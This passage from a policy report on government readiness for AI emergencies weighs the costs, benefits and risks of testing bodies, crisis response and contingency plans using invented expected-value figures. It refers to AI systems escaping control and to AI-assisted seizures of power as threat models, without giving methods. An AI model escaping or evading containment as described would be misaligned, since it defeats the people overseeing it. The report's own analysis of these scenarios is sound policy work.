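Some readiness proposals involve monitoring people directly. Franco suggests that anyone working with Mythos or a comparable tool should undergo background checks, psychological screening and continuous monitoring for problems such as bankruptcy or mental breakdown. That may be reasonable for a few people who control dangerous systems, but applying it to every bank and software company that uses such a model would put many ordinary employees under surveillance. Jackson proposes a public reporting scheme for AI misbehaviour, based on a counterterrorism campaign that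 asked Americans to report suspicious activity. People who report an AI agent under such a scheme could easily end up reporting on its owner too.

A safer design would have cloud providers search their own records for a named model and give officials only the matches. An independent reviewer could then check the log of searches. The reporting scheme could accept complaints about what a system did and delete personal details that investigators do not need.

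### Military advantage and faster development

There is direct evidence that governments turn defensive knowledge into weapons. The NSA found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it secret to use for spying. After hackers stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw in 2017, others used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware. The US has an official process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, but Soghoian considers it skewed.

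AI could make this conflict more common, because a tester who finds a flaw also learns how to exploit it. The NSA is considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research, according to two people cited in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). The rules could require security clearances and give the NSA a first look at findings (Constantin, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, 2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some of this work, but accounts differ on how voluntary the pause was. Soghoian describes it as a shutdown that the NSA imposed.

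A first look at AI encryption research would let the government prepare defences before criminals learned of a weakness. It would also let the NSA exploit the weakness while everyone else remained exposed. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts say the controls would harm national security. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies have an interest in keeping their research unrestricted, but Goldwasser's point holds if other countries' laboratories are close behind.

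Governments could limit the harm by giving a civilian agency such as NIST the findings at the same time as the NSA, with a deadline for warning whoever can fix the problem. An outside panel with security clearances could approve any delay. This would not satisfy people who want governments to have no secret cyber weapons, but it would make it harder for a government to quietly leave the public exposed.

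Readiness might also speed up AI development. The only evidence for this is that some supporters see it as an advantage. Jackson lists support for national racing towards more advanced AI among the benefits of resilience. If backup power makes leaders willing to accept a more dangerous model, some of the safety gain is lost. A government could limit this by requiring developers to meet the same safety standards however good the government's own response plan is.

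### Talent drawn from other safety work

Every safety researcher who joins a government has left another job or turned one down. Some of these hires have been senior. Paul Christiano, who founded an alignment research nonprofit, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and UK AISI's chief scientist came from Google DeepMind. These moves show that governments compete with nonprofits and companies for the same people. They don't show that safety work as a whole suffered, because a researcher may do more good advising a minister than writing another paper.

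How much safety research is lost elsewhere depends on whom a government hires. If 40 of its 100 testers would otherwise have done equally useful safety research, it has added 60 people's work to the field. It can raise that number by retraining biologists and network security specialists, and by lending staff back to universities and nonprofits. Grants also help. In 2025 UK AISI launched a £15 million fund for outside alignment research, which could bring new people into the field.

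### False reassurance

A government that believes it can handle an emergency may try less hard to prevent one. Geographers have described the same problem with flood walls, which encourage people to build behind them, so a flood that gets over the wall does more damage. Before Covid-19, many people in Britain and abroad thought Britain was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. The public inquiry later called that belief dangerously mistaken.

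It is harder to show whether AI response plans have weakened prevention. Jackson says the case for resilience is no argument against prevention, but a minister under pressure from industry could easily cite that case without the caveat. Response plans could also strengthen prevention, since officials who have watched a containment exercise fail may become keener to prevent escapes.

The best safeguard is to be honest about what each plan can't do. Each plan could list the emergencies it would probably fail to contain, such as a highly capable system already embedded in infrastructure, and the legislature could receive that list with any proposal to relax controls on developers. Statements like December's "no immediate threat" could include a review date and name an independent expert who has seen the evidence. The public would still have to trust someone, but it would no longer have to rely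 only on the agency keeping the secret.

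## Estimating expected value and comparing the routes

Officials can see whether a response team has restored a hospital's computers, but they have to estimate how readiness affects extreme risk because they cannot observe a prevented catastrophe. The estimate will be rough, and it is most useful for finding out which assumptions a funding decision depends on.

### A formula and an invented example

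A programme lowers extreme risk only if several things go right, so the estimate is a product of probabilities and shares, minus any risk that the programme adds (H):

risk reduction = (P × S × R × U × F × C) − H

Consider a ten-year, $1 billion programme to detect and contain escaped AI systems. Every value in the table is invented.

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P | Chance of an AI catastrophe in the ten years, without the programme | 2% |
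| S | Share of that risk in scenarios the programme could affect | 30% |
| R | Chance that the programme is ready before the danger arrives | 50% |
| U | Chance that officials use it | 40% |
| F | Fraction of the risk it then removes | 20% |
| C | Counterfactual share: how much of that removal would not have happened anyway | 50% |

Leaving H aside for now, 2% × 30% × 50% × 40% × 20% × 50% = 0.012%. The programme cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.012 percentage points, from 2% to 1.988%. It has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

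The number of lives this saves depends on how bad the catastrophe would be:

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 120 | $8.3 million |
| 100 million | 12,000 | $83,000 |
| 5 billion | 600,000 | $1,700 |

The table keeps the probability at 2% throughout to show the effect of severity, but larger catastrophes are less likely. An advocate can make almost any programme look excellent by multiplying the probability of a disaster that kills a million people by a death toll of billions.

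The middle row's $83,000 per life is cheap by the standards of a rich government. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of saving a life was $11.8 million in 2021. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a US government that counted only its own citizens would expect to save about 480 of them, at $2.1 million each.

### How much the answer moves

The table below varies two of the inputs and leaves the other four alone. It shows the risk reduction in percentage points.

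| | Removes 5% of the risk | Removes 20% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of being ready | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.006 |
| 50% chance of being ready | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.03 |
| 80% chance of being ready | 0.0048 | 0.0192 | 0.048 |

The best cell is 80 times as cost-effective as the worst. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the cost per life saved ranges from about $21,000 to $1.7 million. A careful person could defend any of these values, so a single estimate of a programme's cost-effectiveness deserves little trust.

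Multiplying averages can also mislead when the inputs are correlated. Suppose AI is equally likely to develop slowly or quickly. If it develops slowly, the programme has a 90% chance of being ready and, if ready, removes 35% of the risk. If it develops quickly, those figures are 10% and 5%. The averages are still 50% and 20%, which multiply to 10%. But the correct method is to multiply within each case first, which gives 31.5% and 0.5%, and then average the results to get 16%. The programme therefore reduces risk by 0.019 points instead of 0.012. Nearly all of that benefit comes from the slow case, so it is more useful for a funder to ask whether the programme is worth $1 billion if AI develops slowly.

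### The harm that would cancel the benefit

The benefit disappears if the harm, H, reaches 0.012 percentage points, a relative increase of only 0.6% on a 2% risk.

False reassurance could easily raise the risk by that much. If there is a 5% chance that the programme leads a government to relax its controls on developers, and relaxing them would raise the risk of catastrophe by 12%, the expected increase is 5% × 12% = 0.6%. The programme would then leave extreme risk unchanged on balance, even if its staff performed well.

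This matters more for readiness than for most public spending, because the intended effect is so small relative to the risk it targets. It is a reason to fund safeguards against misuse and overconfidence along with the programme, since halving a harm of this size does as much good as raising the benefit by half. It doesn't show that readiness is harmful, because the 5% and the 12% are invented, like the other figures, and response exercises could also make leaders more cautious.

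### How likely a catastrophe is

A survey of experts gives much higher numbers than 2%. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts also rated the risks in a second scenario, in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

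| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical efforts | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

These figures are not estimates of extreme risk as defined here. The experts' threshold for catastrophe was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as democracy. The financial threshold is low, since natural disasters in the United States cost about that much in an average year, according to the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020). Saeri and colleagues also warn that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Adding the percentages together could count the same disaster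 more than once, because the categories overlap.

Estimates are much lower under a stricter definition. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted only events that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put the chance of AI causing such an event by 2030 at 0.01%, and experts on the subject put it at 0.35%. For 2100, the figures were about 2% and 12%. These forecasts predate ChatGPT and the progress since, so they are probably out of date by an unknown amount.

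More recent forecasts have not resolved the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters now think a major AI-driven harm event is more likely than not by 2050, though such an event could be far smaller than a catastrophe. In surveys of AI researchers, the median estimate for human extinction or something similarly bad has typically been 5% or 10%, but answers in one earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording.

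A 2% chance over ten years of an event that kills 100 million people is therefore a defensible guess, and so is 0.2%. The experts' second column is more helpful for checking the rest of the example. They expected everything that governments and companies might reasonably do to remove around 40–60% of the risk. The invented programme removes 0.6%, or roughly a seventieth of what they expected for dangerous capabilities, which seems plausible for $1 billion. To remove 20% of all AI risk by itself, a programme would need to have nearly half the effect of the whole package.

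### Whether a programme would be ready in time

Forecasts of AI progress have been changing faster than governments can build institutions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* concluded that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

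Other forecasters have expected slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. By December 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so even the superforecasters may have underestimated the pace of progress.

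The danger could arrive years after models become powerful, or never. But a simple calculation shows why the dates matter. If the danger is equally likely to arrive at any point in a given window, the chance that a programme is ready first is the share of the window left once the programme is built.

| Time to build | Danger within 4 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (contact lists, a lead agency, draft orders) | 75% | 90% | 95% |
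| 3 years (a capable testing body) | 25% | 70% | 85% |
| 6 years (a new agency with its own statute and powers) | 0% | 40% | 70% |

The three-year figure is roughly the time Britain took to go from founding its institute to testing the newest models on its hardest simulated network. The six-year figure is a guess. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, a government should put most of its next budget into the top row and into expanding existing testing bodies. Starting a new agency would mostly be a bet that the forecast is wrong, though that may still be a reasonable use of part of the money.

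### What preparedness has returned in other fields

Studies of natural disasters often find that preparation saves several times what it costs. The best-known estimate comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which compared disaster damage in American counties with federal preparedness spending over the previous two presidential terms, adjusting for lasting differences between counties and for nationwide changes. A 1% increase in preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, was associated with 0.105% less damage, or about $49.4 million. That is $7.37 saved per dollar in a single four-year term. After allowing for interest and for projects wearing out, the paper estimates total savings of about $15 per dollar.

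The study's standard error implies a wide 95% range for the one-term figure, roughly $1.60 to $13. Healy and Malhotra also looked separately at spending meant to improve disaster response, such as training for emergency workers, and found no clear extra reduction in damage. This result is less famous but matters more for AI. The savings seem to have come from other work, such as flood control, so the $15 figure is not good evidence for AI response teams. Better responses may still have saved lives, but the study could not detect this because its damage figures covered only property and crops.

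The National Institute of Building Sciences found that federal grants for protection against floods, storms, earthquakes and fires had cost $27 billion since 1995 and would eventually save $160 billion, or $6 per dollar spent. Modern building codes saved $11 per dollar, and strengthening utilities and transport saved $4. The institute could not yet estimate the savings from warning systems and plans for keeping businesses running, which are the measures most like AI readiness.

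The World Food Programme's *Updated Return on Investment for preparedness to respond study* offers a closer comparison. It examined 19 of the agency's preparations for humanitarian emergencies and found that each dollar spent saved $3.40 in response costs and that help arrived 25 days sooner on average. The agency has an incentive to judge its own spending favorably, but time saved is a sensible measure because an AI response plan would have the same aim.

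The wider evidence is more limited than the confident ratios suggest. *Cost-Effectiveness in Humanitarian Work*, a review published by the British government, found limited but favourable rigorous evidence on preparedness. PreventionWeb's *Are we stating the facts?* traced a widely repeated ratio for early warning systems to a statement about the general economic value of national weather services that included no specific evidence about warnings.

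There are stronger reasons not to apply any of these ratios to AI. Engineers can estimate how often a flood wall will help because floods return to the same rivers, but forecasters disagree widely about the risk of an AI catastrophe. They have defended estimates of both 2% and 0.01%, and a programme that returns $6 per dollar at the higher estimate would return 3 cents at the lower one. Unlike a flood, a hostile group or an escaped AI system might also look for ways around the defences.

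Healy and Malhotra's finding about voters probably transfers better to AI. The president's party gained votes in counties that received disaster relief but not in counties that received preparedness money. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. A minister who funds AI readiness can expect little credit from voters, which makes the work easier to cut.

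### Published estimates of what governments should spend

Economists have published several calculations that support large spending on catastrophic risk. They mostly estimate how much safety is worth and assume that spending can increase safety.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety and pollution rules. They consider a decade of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Their argument runs as follows:

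1. The measures reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
2. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the measures save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest official value, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

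With the preferred estimate of a 0.5-point reduction, a higher value per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on caring about future generations.

Step 1 is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a very large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They find that plausible, but admit that a full defence would take more space. They also give no separate figure for the AI measures, so the result is little help in judging whether that $10 billion is well spent.

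The same test gives a much closer result for the invented $1 billion programme. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people worldwide, the roughly 480 American lives are worth $1.7 billion on the harshest official assumptions and about $4.2 billion on the more usual ones. On the harshest assumptions, halving any one of the six inputs would make the programme fail the test.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. His shortest calculation multiplies three numbers:

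- the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1% (0.01);
- the size of the risk (1%);
- the value of a typical American's remaining life, in years of consumption (180).

The product is 1.8%, which is roughly the share of GDP worth spending each year. Jones then ran a fuller model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the first dollar of spending is worth about three times its cost, so if spending were five times less effective, the best level would be zero.

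Jones chose the effectiveness figures as plausible assumptions, because nobody has measured them. One per cent of American GDP is also more than any government could usefully spend on testers and duty officers. It is around $290 billion a year, some 29,000 times the budget of the American testing centre. His work is a good argument that rich countries spend too little on AI risk in total, but funders still have to identify which projects would reduce that risk.

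Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even if the risk of extinction were only about 1%, a planner acting for the whole of society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate it. Scaled down in proportion, removing 0.6% of the risk would be worth 0.06% of annual consumption.

### How private funders decide

Funders have published few estimates of the expected value of AI policy. The grantmaker Claire Zabel gave one reason in an online discussion titled *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (GiveWell is a charity evaluator that publishes costs per life saved). She said AI changes so quickly that funders must keep revising their estimates, which makes each one less useful. Another participant pointed to a published analysis of AI safety YouTubers, whose work is quite different from testing frontier models.

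Most published reasoning is therefore qualitative. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024) compares kinds of work and then individual organisations. It ranks AI policy above alignment research and treats regulation to pause or slow development as the most promising policy goal. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving argues that additional donors can have unusually large effects because many policy groups need money from varied sources, and because its main backer will not fund some of them, such as certain conservative groups. This argument concerns the counterfactual share, since a grant to a group that nobody else would fund may do more good than a larger grant to a better group that would have found the money anyway.

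A private funder also needs a stricter standard than a government. Suppose, as an invented example, that donors have $20 billion in total and hope to remove 10 percentage points of risk. They can afford $20 million for each hundredth of a percentage point. The $1 billion programme costs about $830 million for the same reduction, so donors should not pay for it themselves, even though it passes the government's test. If a $10 million campaign raised the chance that a government would pay for the programme by 10 percentage points, the cost to donors would fall to about $83 million per hundredth of a point. That is still about four times what they can afford, so they would need a cheaper campaign, a better programme or a government that is easier to persuade.

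Side benefits change this calculation for governments more than for donors. If the programme prevented $800 million of ordinary cyber damage over its ten years, its net cost would be $200 million, and the cost per life in the middle row of the earlier table would fall from $83,000 to about $17,000.

### The three routes on four criteria

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence in the earlier sections. The confidence levels show how likely each rating is to stay the same if better evidence becomes available.

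| Criterion | Technical capacity | Crisis response | Contingency planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractability | **High.** Britain built a strong testing body in about three years. Confidence: high | **Medium.** Contact lists are cheap, but stopping copies abroad is hard. Confidence: medium | **High for drafts, low for adoption.** The Senate's safety talks stalled within three weeks. Confidence: medium |
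| Robustness to political change | **Medium.** Britain's institute grew under three prime ministers, but the American centre stopped publishing. Confidence: medium | **Low to medium.** Voters reward relief more than readiness, and strong powers should expire. Confidence: low | **Medium.** A plan costs little to keep, but it goes out of date and its authors move on. Confidence: medium |
| Side benefits | **High.** Testers help defenders against ordinary cyberattacks. Confidence: medium | **High, with serious harms possible.** Teams can handle outages, but officials could abuse their powers. Confidence: medium | **Mixed.** Fallback procedures help often, and triggers for recalling a model rarely do. Confidence: high |
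| Expected value for extreme risk | **Medium to high.** Most other measures need people who can judge a model. Confidence: low | **High in a few emergencies, near zero in the fastest ones.** Confidence: low | **Low alone, but good for its cost** once experts and powers exist. Confidence: low |

Technical capacity ranks first, mainly because it does reasonably well on every criterion and has the best record. Its lead on expected value is the least certain part of the table. Testers have found many dangerous abilities, but there is still little proof that their findings changed what a company released. Crisis response could be worth more, since it acts directly on the emergency, and nobody has yet tried it on a capable escaped system.

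Confidence is low for every entry in the bottom row. Reading more of the existing literature would not raise it much, but exercises that compare prepared and unprepared teams could.

### Why the routes are worth more together

A response plan without experts may send officials to the wrong data centre, and experts without authority can only advise. Because the routes partly multiply one another's value, their combined value is not the sum of their separate values. Invented numbers can illustrate the size of this effect on the chance of stopping an emergency that is small enough to stop.

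| What the government has | Chance of stopping the emergency |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Plan only | 6% |
| Experts only | 10% |
| Response team and powers only | 12% |
| Experts and plan | 15% |
| Response team and plan | 18% |
| Experts and response team | 35% |
| All three | 50% |

Experts add 5 points for a government that has none of the three parts and 32 for one that already has the other two. A response team adds 7 or 35 points in the same two cases, and a plan adds 1 or 15. If three funders each paid for one part and claimed credit for what it added to the other two, their claims would total 82 points, although the whole system added only 45.

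A fairer method, the Shapley value, averages each route's contribution over every order in which a government could build the three. By this measure, the response team contributes about 20 points, the experts 18 and the plan 7. The plan contributes least, but it may cost a twentieth as much as the others. If so, it is the best value per dollar for a government that already has the experts and the response team.

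The right investment to make next therefore depends on what a country already has. Britain has experts but lacks a dedicated plan and a specific power to stop a model, while the EU has that power but needs staff. A funder who applied one ranking of the three routes everywhere would make the wrong choice for at least one of them.

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues supports some of this. Its raters judged that governments would need to prepare 12 of the 13 capabilities mostly in advance, so a country cannot count on improvising those it lacks. Existing agencies could do part of the work against biological and cyber threats, so a programme aimed at those threats has a lower counterfactual share than one aimed at loss of control.

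### What would change the ranking

**Timelines.** If the danger is likely within two or three years, quick measures become the most valuable. These are naming a lead agency, agreeing contacts and halt procedures with companies, adding staff to existing testing bodies and drafting emergency orders. If the danger is more likely in the 2040s, training people and securing a testing body in law become more valuable, and a detailed response plan written today will be obsolete. In Jones's model, the best level of yearly spending rises from 10.2% of GDP when the risk is 20 years away to 16.9% when it is five. But the model assumes that spending starts to reduce risk immediately. A shorter horizon can lower the value of programmes that take a long time to build.

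**Speed of the emergency.** Crisis response loses more value than the other routes if the danger is sudden. If the share of risk that a containment programme could affect falls from 30% to 10%, the programme's benefit falls from 0.012 to 0.004 percentage points. Testing before release or internal use keeps more of its value because it happens before the emergency starts, and so do automatic cut-offs because they don't need an official's decision. If the danger is gradual, there may be no single system to stop, and the most useful people are those who track how much society depends on AI and how well anyone can still check it. Contingency planning may also help less, because draft laws are most useful after a shock and a slow decline may never produce one.

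**The government's intentions.** With leaders who want to reduce the risk, crisis powers may be the most valuable thing to add, since the will to use them already exists. With indifferent leaders, the work has to survive on its side benefits, which favours testers who also help to defend banks and hospitals. Leaders who would abuse the powers are a different matter. Suppose a shutdown power lowers extreme risk by 0.012 points under an honest government, and raises it by 0.1 points under an abusive one by helping it seize control. The power then does more harm than good if the chance of an abusive government is above about 11%:

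0.012 × (1 − *q*) = 0.1 × *q*, so *q* ≈ 0.107

Many people would put the chance higher than that for some countries over the next 20 years. In those countries, money would do more good in courts, legislatures, state governments and allied testing institutes than in a central response office. Someone who thinks an AI-assisted seizure of power is the main danger should draw the same conclusion for almost every country.

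### Regulation and safety research for the same money

Readiness also competes with efforts to stop dangerous systems from being built and with research on making them safe, and the same formula can compare all three. These inputs are again invented. For the law, R is the chance that it passes and takes effect in time.

| Input | Readiness programme | Work towards a licensing law | Technical safety research |
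|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| S | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| R | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| U | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| F | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Risk reduction | 0.012 points | 0.020 points | 0.024 points |

The law and the research both come out ahead of readiness in this estimate, but not by enough to matter. Readiness would beat the law if the law's chance of passing were below 6%, and it would tie with the research if developers used the research a quarter of the time instead of half.

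The case for regulation is that it acts early and so covers sudden disasters that no response could contain. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave most of the responsibility for reducing risk to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers. Many of those who explained their ratings preferred prevention at the source to reacting afterwards. Regulation is politically difficult, however. Work towards a law would cost far less than $1 billion, so its return per dollar could be much higher than the table shows. But that return excludes what companies and customers would pay to comply, and a bad law could do harm for years.

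Safety research is the only one of the three routes that might make a very capable system trustworthy. Elections are also less likely to disrupt it. But developers have to adopt the results, and a method that works on today's models may fail on their successors. A sudden $1 billion might mostly raise salaries, because the number of people who can supervise good research grows slowly. For someone who expects that the first serious escape by an AI system could not be contained, research and regulation are clearly better uses of money than crisis response.

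Technical capacity has a stronger case because regulation and safety research both depend on it. A licensing law requires officials who can tell whether a model meets its conditions, and researchers need tests that show whether a new method works. A government that is unsure which route to favor could hire people to test models first, since most of them would still be useful if it later chose regulation or paid for more safety research.
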